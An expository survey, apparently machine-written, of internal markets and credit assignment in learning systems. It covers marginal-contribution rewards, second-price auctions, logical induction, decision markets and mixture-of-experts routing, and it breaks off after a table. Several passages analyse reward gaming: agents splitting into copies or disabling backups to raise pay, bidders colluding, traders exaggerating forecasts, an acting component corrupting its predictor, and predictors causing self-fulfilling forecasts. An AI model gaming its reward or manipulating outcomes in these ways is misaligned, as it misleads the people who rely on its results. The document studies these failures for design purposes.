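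In *Moral Hazard in Risk-Averse Teams*, Rasmusen (1987) found that the remedy doesn't generally work when agents dislike risk. In some such cases, a "massacre" contract, which punishes all but one agent when output is low, achieves efficient effort even though it balances the budget.

According to *Joint Production in Teams*, a balanced budget and efficient effort are also usually compatible if the payment rule can use enough separate dimensions of output. If each of n agents chooses one kind of effort, the number of dimensions has to exceed n/(n − 1), so two agents need three dimensions and ten agents need only two. Software can record far more than total output, so Holmstrom's theorem restricts an internal market less than it restricts a partnership of people.

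The theorem does not apply to Baum's Hayek machine because its agents act one at a time and can inspect what they buy. An agent buys the world before acting on it, then keeps all of any increase in the world's price. Agents that act simultaneously need another way to be paid for the full effect of their work.

### Subtracting the result without the agent

An internal market can pay each agent its *marginal contribution*, which is the system's result with the agent present minus the result without it. In *Incentives in Teams* (1973), Groves asked how the head of a conglomerate could induce its semi-autonomous subunits to behave as a team. In the late 1990s, David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer at NASA's Ames Research Center studied the same kind of problem for programs that learn from rewards.

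In *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* (1999), Wolpert and Tumer asked how to reward each agent so that agents pursuing their own rewards also achieve a goal for the whole system. They thought programmers had an advantage over economists here because a programmer can choose what each agent tries to maximize. People have interests of their own, so an economist may need an auction to get honest information from them. Wolpert and Tumer expected trading with money to improve results for some goals and worsen them for others, but they did not know which.

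If G is the system's result and z describes what all the agents did, their reward for agent i is:

reward(i) = G(z) − G(z with i's actions removed)

Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer (1999), in *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems*, call this the "wonderful life utility," after the Frank Capra film in which a man sees what the world would be like if he had never lived. Agent i cannot change the second term, the system's result without agent i, so switching to an action that raises its reward by 5 also raises the system's result by 5.

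Paying every agent the full result G would align them as well as paying each for the difference it makes. But in a system of 1,000 agents, G changes mostly because of what the other 999 do, so an agent can hardly tell whether its own action helped. Subtracting the result the system would have had without the agent removes most of this noise.

### Choosing a night at the bar

Wolpert and colleagues tested these rewards on a version of the El Farol bar problem, which the economist Brian Arthur had introduced in 1994. Each week, each of 168 agents chooses one of seven nights to visit a bar. A night with y visitors is worth y × e^(−y/6) to the system. This value is highest with six visitors and nearly zero when the bar is packed. There are too many agents for every night to have six visitors, so the best arrangement sends six agents to each of six nights and the other 132 to the seventh.

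Each agent learned from its own past rewards which night to choose. After 2,000 weeks, typical runs gave these results:

| What each agent receives | Average result per week |
|---|---|
| An equal share of its night's value | 3.25 |
| The value of the whole week | 6.01 |
| Its marginal contribution | 13.05 |

The equal split fails because an agent's reward doesn't reflect the crowding it causes. A night is worth 2.21 with six visitors and 2.18 with seven, but the seventh visitor still receives a share of 0.31, much more than its share on the packed night. Agents therefore leave the packed night until all seven nights are overcrowded. Under marginal contributions, the seventh visitor receives −0.03, so it does better by staying on the packed night, where its contribution is almost exactly zero.

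Agents rewarded with the value of the whole week eventually found the best arrangement too, but they took about 6,500 weeks, more than 30 times as long as agents rewarded with their marginal contributions. They also needed the attendance figures for all seven nights, whereas an agent can calculate its marginal contribution from the attendance on its own night.

### Routing around a new road

*Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox* (Wolpert and Tumer, 2011) applied the method to computer networks. (2011 is the date of a copy posted online, and the newest work the paper cites is from 2002.) Routers commonly send data along whichever path currently looks fastest, without considering the delays this causes for other traffic.

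Under this rule, adding a connection can make everyone worse off, an effect called Braess' paradox. Suppose six drivers divide equally between two routes, and each has a cost of 83. Then a new road links the routes, and it looks like a shortcut to any single driver. Once the drivers adjust, two take the shortcut and the busiest stretches carry four drivers instead of three. Everyone's cost rises to 92, and no driver can lower it by changing routes alone.

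Wolpert and Tumer compared routers that always took the cheapest path with routers that learned from an estimate of their marginal contribution. At the heaviest load in one network of this shape, the average costs per unit of data were:

| | Original network | With the extra link |
|---|---|---|
| Cheapest path | 72.00 | 87.37 |
| Marginal contribution | 72.25 | 73.41 |

In a smaller network, the extra link raised the cost from 8.07 to 10.40 under the cheapest-path rule but lowered it from 8.07 to 7.88 with the learning routers.

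Wolpert and Tumer describe their learning routers as severely handicapped because the routers had to estimate costs that the cheapest-path routers knew exactly. But in these runs, a program that knew the load on every router made about half of the learning routers' decisions. Without it, the learning routers did about as well as the cheapest-path rule in one network and worse in the largest. The experiments therefore support the choice of reward more strongly than the claim that simple learners can manage with little information.

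### Redundant and indispensable agents

Marginal contributions need not add up to the reward. Suppose a job pays 100 and two agents are available:

| How the agents are related | Contribution of each | Total payment |
|---|---|---|
| Either can do the whole job | 0 | 0 |
| Each does a separate half | 50 | 100 |
| The job needs both | 100 | 200 |

If income decides which agents survive, the system may lose both agents in the redundant pair, even though it needs one of them. Each earns nothing but still pays for computing time, so both may run out of money. Deleting agents one at a time would prevent this, because the remaining agent's contribution rises to 100 once the other is gone.

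Paying the indispensable pair costs the funder twice what the job brings in. The funder could recover the money by charging each agent a fixed fee of 50, which wouldn't change the agents' incentives because it doesn't depend on what they do. But to set the fee, the funder would need to know in advance roughly how much each agent will earn.

Agents could also exploit the rule by splitting into parts. If an agent that earns 100 for a job splits into five parts, all required for the job, each part has a marginal contribution of 100, so together they earn 500 for the same work. The round-robin scheduler had a similar flaw, since a process could get more processor time by starting copies of itself.

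The proof that marginal contributions align an agent with the system also assumes that the agent can't influence the result the system subtracts. Suppose an agent has a backup that could do the same job. The agent earns 0, but if it can disable the backup, or store its work in a form the backup can't read, its pay rises to 100 while the system gains nothing and becomes more fragile. Wolpert and Tumer's theorem deals with this by removing the agent's actions and everything they affected, so the backup's failure would also disappear from the comparison. In practice, the system would have to know what each agent had affected, and Wolpert and Tumer call their estimate for the routers "rather poor."

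Calculating the result without an agent can also take a lot of computation. Wolpert and Tumer avoid rerunning the system by setting the agent's part in the record of what happened to zero and applying the formula for G to the altered record. This works for a bar or a network, where the result can be calculated from a count. But if 1,000 agents wrote a computer program together, there would be no formula for how good the program would have been without one of them. The system might have to repeat the work 1,000 times, leaving out a different agent each time.

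*Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects* describes a refinement that compares an agent's action with its average action instead of with the agent's absence. This gives the agent an even clearer signal but is harder to compute.

### Selection by pivotal votes

Wolpert and Tumer's agents learned individually. In a more recent model, successful agents spread by imitation, which is closer to a market that copies its richest members. Wang, Su and Plotkin (2026), in *An evolutionary origin of collective decision making in humans and machines*, simulated about 10,000 individuals that had to predict a yes-or-no outcome. Each saw only one of the factors that determined the outcome. They voted in 101 groups, and the majority of the groups decided the collective prediction.

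When rewards depended on each individual's own accuracy, all individuals came to watch the single most informative factor, and the population lost the variety it needed. Wang and colleagues instead rewarded an individual only when removing its opinion, or adding a second copy of it, would change the group's verdict. The reward was positive if the opinion pointed in the direction that would correct the population's error. Individuals then copied more highly rewarded members of their own group.

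The population was 92 to 97 percent accurate on four problems with two factors. On problems where the factors interact, populations with only one layer of voting, or with two layers but no test for pivotal opinions, did no better than chance. Selection by income can therefore produce good collective decisions if the income reflects each individual's effect on the outcome. However, the model has no money or cost of computing, and a central program calculates every payoff from the correct answers.

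### An auction that calculates the difference

In a second-price auction, the winner's profit equals its marginal contribution. No one has to calculate that contribution, because the highest losing bid, if honest, is the value the item would produce without the winner. Suppose one agent values an item at 10 and the highest competing bid is an honest 7. Without the first agent, the item would go to the other bidder and produce 7 instead of 10. The winner pays 7, so its profit is 3, which is the difference it makes.

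*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) shows that this connection is general. The second-price auction is the simplest case of the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, under which each participant pays for the loss its presence causes the others. This gives the same formula as the reward based on marginal contribution. In both cases, the system subtracts a term that doesn't depend on the agent's own action, so the agent can't manipulate it.

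Under a first-price rule, used in the bucket brigade and the Hayek machine, the winner pays its own bid, so it profits only by bidding less than its full value. If two bidders' values are equally likely to lie anywhere between zero and some maximum, each does best to bid half its value. This is harmless if both shade their bids equally, but in a chain of sales, the agent that produced the state receives only the reduced bid, so it learns to undervalue its work.

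### Buying and selling states

Chang, Kaushik and colleagues (2020), in *Decentralized Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the first-price sales of these earlier markets with second-price auctions. Each agent controls one fixed action, such as moving left, and learns only how much to bid in each state of the task. As in the Hayek machine, the winner acts and then sells the resulting state. Its profit is:

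reward now + γ × highest bid in the next state − second-highest bid in this state

As in ZCS, γ is the discount factor. Losing agents earn nothing. The agents don't accumulate wealth, and the system never deletes or copies them. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard learning method, adjusts each agent's bids to raise its profits.

Baum had observed that an agent should bid the total reward the system can expect if that agent acts now and the system acts as well as possible afterward. Chang and colleagues proved that the agents are in equilibrium when they all bid this way. The highest bidder is always the agent with the best action, so the system behaves optimally. As far as they knew, no one had proved this for the bidding rules in earlier designs. For tasks with a fixed time limit, this equilibrium is also the only one that remains after repeatedly discarding bids that are never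 better than some alternative and sometimes worse.

The theorem doesn't guarantee that learning will lead to this equilibrium, and there are also bad equilibria. Suppose one agent's action is worth 1 and another's is worth 2, but the first agent bids 100 and the second bids 0. The worse agent wins and pays nothing. The better agent would have to pay 100 to win something worth 2, so neither has a reason to change its bid.

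The theorem also assumes that agents care only about the current transaction. *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions* (2026), which studies similar auctions among language models, identifies this shortsightedness as one of the two key assumptions behind the result. The other is that every agent has an exact clone.

### Why each agent has a clone

In the formula for profit, the seller receives the highest bid, but the buyer pays only the second-highest. If the bids are 90 and 50, the buyer pays 50 and the seller receives 90, so the sale creates 40 from nothing. The buyer could bid 900 and still pay 50, and the seller would then learn that producing this state is worth 900. Chang and colleagues call this a market bubble. In a market where agents kept their earnings, a buyer and seller could fund each other indefinitely this way, which conservation of money is supposed to prevent.

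To stop this, Chang and colleagues gave each agent a clone that controls the same action. Both value every state equally, so they submit the same bid at the equilibrium where agents bid honestly. This makes the highest and second-highest bids equal, so the buyer pays exactly what the seller receives. The clone also makes overbidding risky, because an agent that bids 100 for something worth 1 may have to pay more than 1 if its clone overbids too.

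Under this solution, no agent makes a profit, because cloning makes every agent redundant and a redundant agent's marginal contribution is zero. This doesn't matter for agents that only have to learn what to bid. But if a market charged for computing time and deleted agents that ran out of money, it would eventually delete all of them at the equilibrium the theorem describes.

While agents are still learning, clones don't bid exactly alike, so the payment rule still matters. Chang and colleagues compared three:

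| Payment rule | Buyer pays | Seller receives | Weakness without clones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bucket brigade | Highest bid | Highest bid | Buyers gain by bidding too little |
| Vickrey | Second-highest bid | Highest bid | Sales create money |
| Credit-conserving Vickrey | Second-highest bid | Second-highest bid | Sellers may receive too little |

They tested the last weakness in a task called Duality, which has two useful states, 0 and 1. In state 1, agent A can earn 0.5 and move the system to state 0, or agent B can earn 0.3 and leave it in state 1. In state 0, B can earn 0.5 and return the system to state 1, while A's action leads to a trap with endless losses. The best plan is for A and B to alternate, which earns 0.5 per step.

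Without clones, A bids 0 in state 0, so B buys that state for nothing and A receives nothing for producing it. In state 1, A therefore bids only its immediate reward of 0.5. B can earn 0.3 by staying in state 1 and then sell the state to itself at A's bid of 0.5, so it bids 0.8 (ignoring the discount). B wins every time, and the system earns 0.3 per step. If B has a clone, the two compete for state 0, A receives the state's full value, and alternating becomes profitable.

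### Results from a corridor to handwritten digits

In the simplest experiment, the task ended after one choice among four actions, with rewards of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. Agents with clones learned bids closest to these values and made the best choices. First-price bidders and second-price bidders without clones did worse, as did agents trained only on the external reward.

The Chain task is a corridor in which five moves to the right lead to a reward of 0.8, and the attempt ends after 20 steps. None of the markets without clones found the best strategy. Under both rules that conserve money, bids in these markets fell close to zero, so little of the final reward reached the early states. Under the Vickrey rule, a bubble formed and the agent for moving left outbid the agent for moving right. The market with clones and the credit-conserving rule learned fastest. In Duality, too, the market with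 clones found a better strategy than the market without them.

Chang and colleagues used this version for two larger tasks. In Two Rooms, the agents were previously trained routines for opening a door, reaching a green square and reaching a blue one. The market first learned to reach the green square, then had to switch when only reaching the blue square earned a reward. It learned to reach each square faster than a single learner that chose among the same routines, and the switch changed fewer of its network weights. A learner that controlled each small movement directly never learned to reach the green square.

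In the Mental Rotation task, the system received handwritten digits that had been rotated and shifted. Six kinds of agent could each turn or move the image, and the system earned a reward of 1 if an existing classifier then recognized the digit. The average reward was 0.933.

The results on these tasks are good evidence that second-price markets can learn to assign credit over several steps. But the tasks are much shorter than Hayek3's Blocks World problems, and the programmers supplied every action in advance, whereas Hayek3 had to create its own agents.

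### Changing one decision at a time

The quick adaptation in Two Rooms led to a second paper. In *Modularity in Reinforcement Learning via Algorithmic Independence in Credit Assignment*, Chang, Kaushik and colleagues (2021) asked when a learner can correct one decision without disturbing others that were already right.

They proved that methods which adjust the probabilities of actions directly, such as PPO, can't keep the corrections independent. The probabilities must add up to 1, so a correction to one action depends on the others. Methods that add up rewards over several steps have a similar problem, because decisions at different steps share the same total. Learning from only the next step avoids both problems, provided the sequence never returns to a state and each action has its own separate network. The second-price market meets these conditions even though its agents learn by PPO,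 because PPO here adjusts each agent's bids separately instead of adjusting one set of probabilities over all the actions.

Chang and colleagues tested the idea on nine small tasks, each differing from an earlier task by one decision. The market adapted faster than PPO on all nine. Its advantage was greatest when the last of three decisions changed, when it was 13.9 times as efficient as PPO. PPO with a separate network for each action fell between the two. In the case they examined closely, this version first unlearned the two earlier decisions, which were still correct, then had to relearn them.

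Another experiment tested forgetting. The systems learned task A, then task B, then returned to A. The market relearned A more than ten times as efficiently as ordinary PPO, but PPO with separate networks did just as well. The benefit here apparently came from keeping the agents' networks separate rather than from the market's way of assigning credit.

Q-learning, an older method that estimates the value of each action one step at a time, has the same modularity when it stores a separate value for every state and action, so an auction isn't necessary for this property either. The 2021 results therefore support local credit and separate agents more than prices.

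### When bidders cooperate

Honest bidding is the best strategy in a second-price auction only if bidders act separately. Suppose two agents value a state at 10 and 7, so the winner normally pays 7. If the lower bidder agrees to bid 0, the winner pays nothing and can give its partner 3, which leaves both better off. Under the credit-conserving rule, the agent that produced the state then receives nothing and learns to stop producing it. Under the ordinary Vickrey rule, that agent still receives 10, but all of it is newly created money.

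Learning programs can discover how to collude. *The Problem of Social Cost in Multi-Agent General Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives an example in which two refineries, each controlled by a learning agent, bid for pollution permits in a Vickrey–Clarke–Groves auction. The agents learned to collude when they were rewarded for their combined profit. When each was rewarded for its own profit and the other's losses, competition kept the permit price well above zero, and the price eventually fluctuated around $550.

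An internal market can unintentionally give agents a shared interest. In the Hayek machine, new agents pay their creators part of their profits, so a creator gains when its offspring buy at low prices. Clones are also well suited to collusion because each can predict what the other will do. Chang and colleagues' clones shared network weights but still learned to bid close to their true values, perhaps because each learned from the profits on its own purchases and had no way to pay the other.

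*Online Learning for Dynamic Vickrey-Clarke-Groves Mechanism in Sequential Auctions under Unknown Environments* (Leon and Etesami, 2025) describes a central seller that learns how bidders' values change over a long series of auctions and uses what it learns to set each bidder's allocation and payment. This is meant to keep bidding honest even when one sale affects bidders' values in later ones. But the seller has to learn a model of the whole market, which is much of the work that prices were supposed to make unnecessary. Even the right payments don't stop bidders from agreeing on their bids beforehand.

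## Reasoning modelled as a market of traders and bidders (2016–2024)

Two theories describe a single reasoner as a market. In the first, the market's prices are the reasoner's beliefs, and in the second, the winning bid determines what the reasoner does. Both theories include proofs of what internal trading can guarantee when there isn't enough time to calculate the right answer, but neither is a design for a practical program.

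### Betting on mathematics

Standard probability theory assumes that a reasoner knows every logical consequence of its beliefs. Such a reasoner would never be unsure about any digit of π, because the definition of π determines them all. A real computer often can't calculate a remote digit in time but still needs a sensible degree of belief about it.

*Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, proposed a standard for a reasoner's beliefs about mathematical statements. Each statement has a share that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. Every day, the reasoner posts a price for each share and buys or sells at that price. A price of 50 cents means the reasoner considers the statement 50 percent likely. The traders are programs that place orders, and a slow theorem prover settles the bets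 as it proves or refutes statements.

In a shorter version, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues call the market a *logical inductor* if, roughly, no efficient trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. A trader is efficient if its computing time grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of days.

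Suppose a trader can quickly recognize a certain family of true statements, although proving each one takes years. If the reasoner keeps pricing such statements at 80 cents or less, the trader can buy one share, wait for the proof, collect $1 and start again. It never risks more than 80 cents and gains at least 20 cents each time, so its profits grow without limit. A logical inductor can therefore price only finitely many of these statements at 80 cents or less. The same argument works for any price below $1, so the reasoner comes to believe such statements long before it has proofs. Similarly, if no efficient program can predict the binary digits of π, the price of "this digit is 1" must approach 50 cents.

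Garrabrant and his colleagues also showed how to compute such prices. For any trader, there are prices at which it has nothing to gain. If it buys a share below 60 cents and sells above, that price is 60 cents. If it buys at any price, that price is $1, where buying can't make a profit. The algorithm combines the traders into one "supertrader," adding more each day, and sets prices that the supertrader can't exploit. The search for these prices is far too slow for practical use.

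A trader in this market profits only by correcting a mistaken price, so the traders that earn the most are the ones that improve the reasoner's beliefs. This depends on the theorem prover, which settles bets regardless of what anyone has traded. But if market prices imply that an action is bad, the reasoner doesn't take it, and bets on what would have happened never settle. No trader can then profit by showing that the action was good. Garrabrant described this obstacle in 2017, and it is one reason a logical inductor's prices are not a reliable guide to action.

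### Bidding for the right to decide

Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, let programs bid for the decision itself. The reasoner faces a long series of decisions, each with a finite set of options and a reward between 0 and 1. It learns only the reward of the option it takes. The bidders are called hypotheses. For each decision, a hypothesis recommends one option and states the reward to expect, which is called its promise. Then:

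1. Each hypothesis bids its promise or all its wealth, whichever is lower.
2. The reasoner takes the option that the highest bidder recommends, and adopts the winning bid as its own estimate of the reward.
3. The winner pays its bid and receives the reward.
4. Every hypothesis, including the losers, receives a small allowance.

Ignoring allowances, suppose a hypothesis with a wealth of 3 always promises 1 for an option that pays 0.5. It loses 0.5 each time it wins. After five wins it has only 0.5 left to bid, so a hypothesis that accurately promises 0.6 will outbid it.

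The winner here collects the reward for a single decision and, unlike a winner in Baum's Hayek machine, has nothing to sell to the next winner. Oesterheld and colleagues deliberately limit the theory to making the present decision well, so it does not address how to credit early steps in a long task.

Without allowances, a good hypothesis that started with nothing or lost its money through bad luck could never bid again. But allowances also add new money to the market, and Baum and Durdanovic found that new money from outside destroyed cooperation in Hayek3. The theory therefore requires each hypothesis's total allowance to grow without limit while the average amount handed out per round shrinks to zero. Giving hypothesis i an allowance of 1/(n × i²) in round n satisfies both conditions.

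These conditions limit how much bad hypotheses can cost. A hypothesis can't bid more than it has, so wealth never falls below zero. The hypotheses' total wealth equals all the allowances, plus all the rewards, minus all the winning bids, which are also the reasoner's estimates. It follows that:

total estimates − total rewards ≤ total allowances

Under the rule above, the allowances total about 12.3 after 1,000 rounds, so the reasoner can't have overestimated its rewards by more than about 0.012 per round on average. This limit falls toward zero as the rounds continue.

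The auction also prevents the reasoner from ignoring a promising hypothesis forever. Suppose a hypothesis keeps promising more than the reasoner's estimate but keeps losing the auction. Its wealth must then be lower than its promise, and therefore lower than 1. Because its total allowance keeps growing, it must have lost the money in rounds when it won and the reward fell short of its promise. The reasoner has therefore tested the hypothesis repeatedly and has a growing record of its failures. Oesterheld and colleagues call a reasoner a *boundedly rational inductive agent* if it does not overestimate in the long run and rejects attractive hypotheses only on such evidence.

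They proved that if an efficient hypothesis can identify an option that always pays at least L, the reasoner's long-run average reward will be at least L. A similar result holds for options whose payoffs no efficient program can predict, with the average payoff in place of L. Suppose the reasoner repeatedly chooses between a fixed payment and a payment equal to some remote binary digit of π. Under standard decision theory, the reasoner can only calculate the digit. If the digits are unpredictable to it, a boundedly rational inductive agent learns to take the fixed payment when that payment is above 0.5 and the digit when it is below 0.5.

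The long run can be very long. With allowances of 1/(n × i²), hypothesis number 10 needs about 3 × 10²¹ rounds to collect 0.5. Allowances of 1/(√n × i²) would reduce this to about 660 rounds, but they would also raise the total handed out after 1,000 rounds from 12.3 to about 102, and the possible overestimate to 0.10 per round. Larger allowances therefore let the reasoner test new hypotheses sooner but also fund more bad decisions.

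Running the auction takes slightly more computing time than the bidders are allowed, and no design can avoid this. If the reasoner needed no more time than its bidders are allowed, a hypothesis could compute the reasoner's choice in advance, recommend a different one and promise a reward of 1. The reasoner would never test that hypothesis, which would break the second requirement.

The theory judges a hypothesis only by rewards that the reasoner received, not by what another option would have given. In many other theories of learning, the goal is instead to minimize regret, the difference between the reward received and the best reward available. Oesterheld and colleagues give an example in which minimizing regret leads to a smaller reward, because the rewards depend on how likely the reasoner is to choose the first option. A reasoner that always chooses the first option receives 0.75, although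 the second would have given it 1. One that always chooses the second receives only 0.25 but has no regret, because the first would have given it no more.

The theory is less definite when two such reasoners play each other. In the prisoner's dilemma with the scores from Axelrod's tournaments, they can learn to cooperate and earn 3 points each, even though each considers only the current round. But the theory guarantees each only 1 point, the score for mutual defection, and many outcomes in between are possible. In the proof that they can cooperate, each reasoner tests pro-defection hypotheses only in rounds when the other defects too, so those hypotheses earn a poor record.

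### When forecasts decide which forecasts count

A system could also separate forecasting from deciding. In a decision market, traders forecast how likely each option is to succeed, and the system takes the option with the best forecast. Othman and Sandholm (2010) showed in *Decision Rules and Decision Markets* that this design can reward traders for misleading the system.

Suppose traders change a shared forecast one after another, and the system pays each for improving it. Let the outcome be 1 for success and 0 for failure. A trader that changes the forecast from p to p′ receives:

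(outcome − p)² − (outcome − p′)²

If the true chance of success is q, the expected payment is (q − p)² − (q − p′)². This is highest when p′ equals q, so a trader does best by reporting what it believes, as long as the event will be observed whatever the forecast is.

Now suppose the system has to choose between options A and B. The forecast for A is 0.70, which is correct. The forecast for B is 0.30, but a trader knows that B's true chance is 0.65. The system takes the option with the higher forecast and cancels all bets on the other:

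| New forecast for B | Option taken | Trader's expected gain | True chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 (no change) | A | 0 | 70% |
| 0.65 (honest) | A | 0 | 70% |
| 0.71 (exaggerated) | B | 0.1189 | 65% |

An honest correction would earn the trader 0.35², or 0.1225, if the system tried B. But A still has the higher forecast, so the system chooses A and the trader earns nothing. If the trader exaggerates slightly, the system chooses B, the worse option, and the trader earns 0.1189, which is 0.1225 minus a penalty of 0.06², or 0.0036, for the new error.

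Other traders have little reason to correct the inflated forecast for B. A trader could earn about 0.0011 by lowering it from 0.71 to just above 0.70, but lowering it to the true value would cancel the bet. A trader that now expects to lose an earlier bet on A also has a reason to promote B, because that bet is canceled if the system takes B.

The auction of Oesterheld and colleagues doesn't reward this exaggeration. A hypothesis that promised 0.71 for B would win, pay 0.71 and receive 0.65 on average, for an average loss of 0.06. Its income comes from the result of the decision, whereas the trader in a decision market earns money because an earlier forecast was even less accurate than its own.

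The known remedy for decision markets is to choose partly at random. *Decision Markets with Good Incentives* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2011) shows that this restores honest incentives if the system takes every option with some probability above zero and divides each payment by the probability of the option it took. If it takes B with a probability of 0.05, a payment for a forecast about B is 20 times as large but occurs a twentieth as often. The trader's expected payment is then the same whether or not its forecast makes B more likely. In the example, the honest correction now earns 0.1225, more than the 0.1189 that the exaggeration still earns.

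The cost is that the system sometimes has to take an option it believes is worse. It can make this rarer, but only by raising the stakes for traders. If the trader corrects the forecast for B honestly and the system tries B, the trader still loses money whenever B happens to fail:

| Chance of taking the option with the lower forecast | System's overall chance of success | Honest trader's loss if the system tries B and it fails |
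|---|---|---|
| 5% | 69.75% | 6.65 |
| 1% | 69.95% | 33.25 |
| 0.1% | 69.995% | 332.50 |

In an internal market where agents can't spend more than they have, the larger losses would shut out traders with little money, even when they knew the most about B. If the worse option could do permanent damage, even a 0.1 percent chance of taking it might be unacceptable.

In *Securities Based Decision Markets*, Wang and Pfeiffer (2021) designed a decision market in which participants trade securities instead of reporting probabilities. Expected payoffs are the same under both designs, but actual payoffs can be distributed differently. In *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems*, Wang and Pfeiffer (2022) simulated a decision market among learning agents that each held part of the information needed for a repeated choice. Scoring probability reports with a rule that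 rewards honesty allowed the agents to learn the task.

### Why learning to act is harder than learning to predict

Abram Demski, who co-wrote the 2023 theory, had argued in *The Credit Assignment Problem* (2019) that prediction has a basic advantage over action. When a forecast is wrong, the observation shows which way to correct it. But if an action earns a reward of 0.4, the reward doesn't show whether another action would have earned more, or whether this action was responsible for it at all. Demski called this difference the "gradient gap," where a gradient is a direction in which a learner can improve.

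Many learning systems deal with the gap by training one part to predict rewards and using those predictions to train the part that acts. Demski argued that the predicting part then needs protection from the acting part, which could otherwise bias the predictions in favour of its own choices. He cited the bucket brigade's parasites as an example of how easily credit assignment can be corrupted. Lenat had protected part of Eurisko from the program's own rules for a similar reason.

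Demski was unhappy with this division because a fully protected predictor can't take practical needs into account, such as which predictions matter and how much computing time to give them. An internal market would normally settle those questions by price. He labeled the post "slightly crazy" and its main claims conjecture.

One reader challenged the argument of *The Credit Assignment Problem* in the comments by proposing to pay each part its marginal contribution. Demski replied that a system learning as it goes can't rerun the past without one of its parts, so it would still need a model to predict the result. Another reader objected that this reward could favor fragile groups of parts that can't work without one another.

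A more damaging objection concerned REINFORCE, a method that makes actions more likely when reward follows them. It credits many irrelevant actions, but these errors tend to average out. Demski first answered that REINFORCE works only when experience divides into separate episodes. The commenter suggested removing that limit by giving less credit to older actions, and Demski conceded that this was a plausible counterexample. A separate predictor may therefore speed up learning without being strictly necessary.

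A third exchange was about whether the predictor would always need protection. One commenter compared it to a pocket calculator and argued that a capable system would have reason to keep its beliefs accurate, because accurate beliefs help it reach its goals. The commenter saw the danger earlier in training, when the system could corrupt its predictor but did not yet understand why it shouldn't. Demski largely agreed, and added that the predictor would be harder to fool if it could see what the acting part was planning.

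### Forecasts that change what they forecast

Even a well-protected predictor can cause trouble if its forecasts affect events. Demski explored this in another 2019 post, *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic*, a short story about a powerful forecasting system. If the system forecasts that stocks will rise, people buy, and stocks rise. Several forecasts might each come true if announced, and accuracy alone gives no reason to choose the one that is best for people.

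Markets have a further problem because they pay traders for improving on earlier forecasts. Suppose an event has a forecast of 0.05 and a trader can cause it. Under the quadratic payment rule, the trader can raise the forecast to 0.99, cause the event and collect 0.95² − 0.01², or about 0.90. It would earn almost nothing by leaving an accurate forecast alone. The market therefore rewards traders for causing unlikely events, including ones that harm the system. The owner wants a trader that reduces error only by changing its forecast, never by changing the event. Demski's *Partial Agency* discusses learners of this general kind, which respond to one way their choices affect their payoff and ignore another.

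John Maxwell (2019), in *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)*, doubted that a predictor would seek out self-fulfilling forecasts by default. Maxwell expected it to model itself like any other object, without recognizing that object as itself, and offered a prize for showing how this could go wrong. Evan Hubinger replied that training favors simple models, and that a predictor could model itself more simply by reusing the machinery that already produces its forecasts than by storing a second description.

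Lukas Finnveden argued that the predictor's beliefs about itself mattered less than its training. If its forecasts influence the events it is scored on, training will favor models that find self-fulfilling forecasts, because those forecasts come true. Finnveden agreed that this probably wouldn't happen if the system learned only from data its forecasts couldn't affect and then stopped learning, as in the ordinary training on recorded examples that Maxwell was describing. An internal market that chooses actions and keeps learning from the results lacks that protection.

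Demski added that such forecasts can arise without anyone looking for them. Suppose a person often asks the system what they will do next and tends to follow the answer. The person's behavior becomes a little more regular, the system learns the new pattern, and its next forecasts make the behavior more regular still. In *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren't Always About Self-Awareness*, Maxwell later described how a predictor without a detailed model of itself can also produce self-fulfilling forecasts, because it believes that extremely accurate predictors exist.

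## How compute is divided inside and among language-model systems (2017–2026)

Large language models divide computing time at two levels. Inside many models, a router sends each piece of text to a few of several hundred subnetworks. Among models, a lead model splits a job into parts and gives them to other running copies. A central program divides the computing time in both cases, although some routers turn out to calculate prices. Auctions in which language models bid for work exist mainly as research systems, and few let agents build up wealth.

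### Experts that learn by being chosen

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. In a *mixture-of-experts* model, some layers contain many parallel subnetworks, called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. According to its technical report, *Kimi K3* (2026), 104 billion of them are active at any one time, and each token goes through 16 of 896 experts. Han and Zhong (2025) note in *A Theoretical Framework for Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing of Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* that recent GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek models also use this design.

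In its basic form, the router handles each token in three steps:

1. It gives every expert a score for how well the expert suits the token.
2. It picks the K experts with the highest scores.
3. Those experts process the token, and the layer adds up their outputs, giving more weight to experts with higher scores.

The router learns along with the rest of the model. In the version described in *BASE Layers* (Lewis, Bhosale and colleagues, 2021), if an expert's output for a token improves the model's final prediction, training raises the expert's score for similar tokens, and if the output is unhelpful, training lowers the score. The expert's credit therefore depends on the result of the whole model, as it does when a system pays agents for their marginal contributions, but the model doesn't have to run again without each expert. Because the layers between an expert and the final prediction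 are mathematical functions with known slopes, a single backward calculation gives the credit for all the active experts. This is probably the main reason that mixture-of-experts models have worked without internal payments.

However, the calculation gives credit only to experts that the router chose. An expert that scores slightly higher at the start receives more tokens, learns faster and then scores even higher. Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues (2017) found in *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* that their router tended to settle on the same few experts, an imbalance they called "self-reinforcing".

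Their remedy was to add two penalties, called auxiliary losses, to the prediction error that training minimizes. One penalty grows when the experts' total weights in the output are unequal. An expert could still receive a few tokens with large weights while another received many with small ones, so the second penalty grows when the numbers of tokens are unequal. They tested several strengths on a language model with 256 experts. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, so lower is better:

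| Strength of weight penalty | Strength of token penalty | Perplexity | Busiest expert's load, relative to average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 39.8 | 17.80 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 35.6 | 1.47 |
| 0 | 0.2 | 35.7 | 1.15 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 35.6 | 1.14 |
| 1 | 1 | 35.7 | 1.07 |

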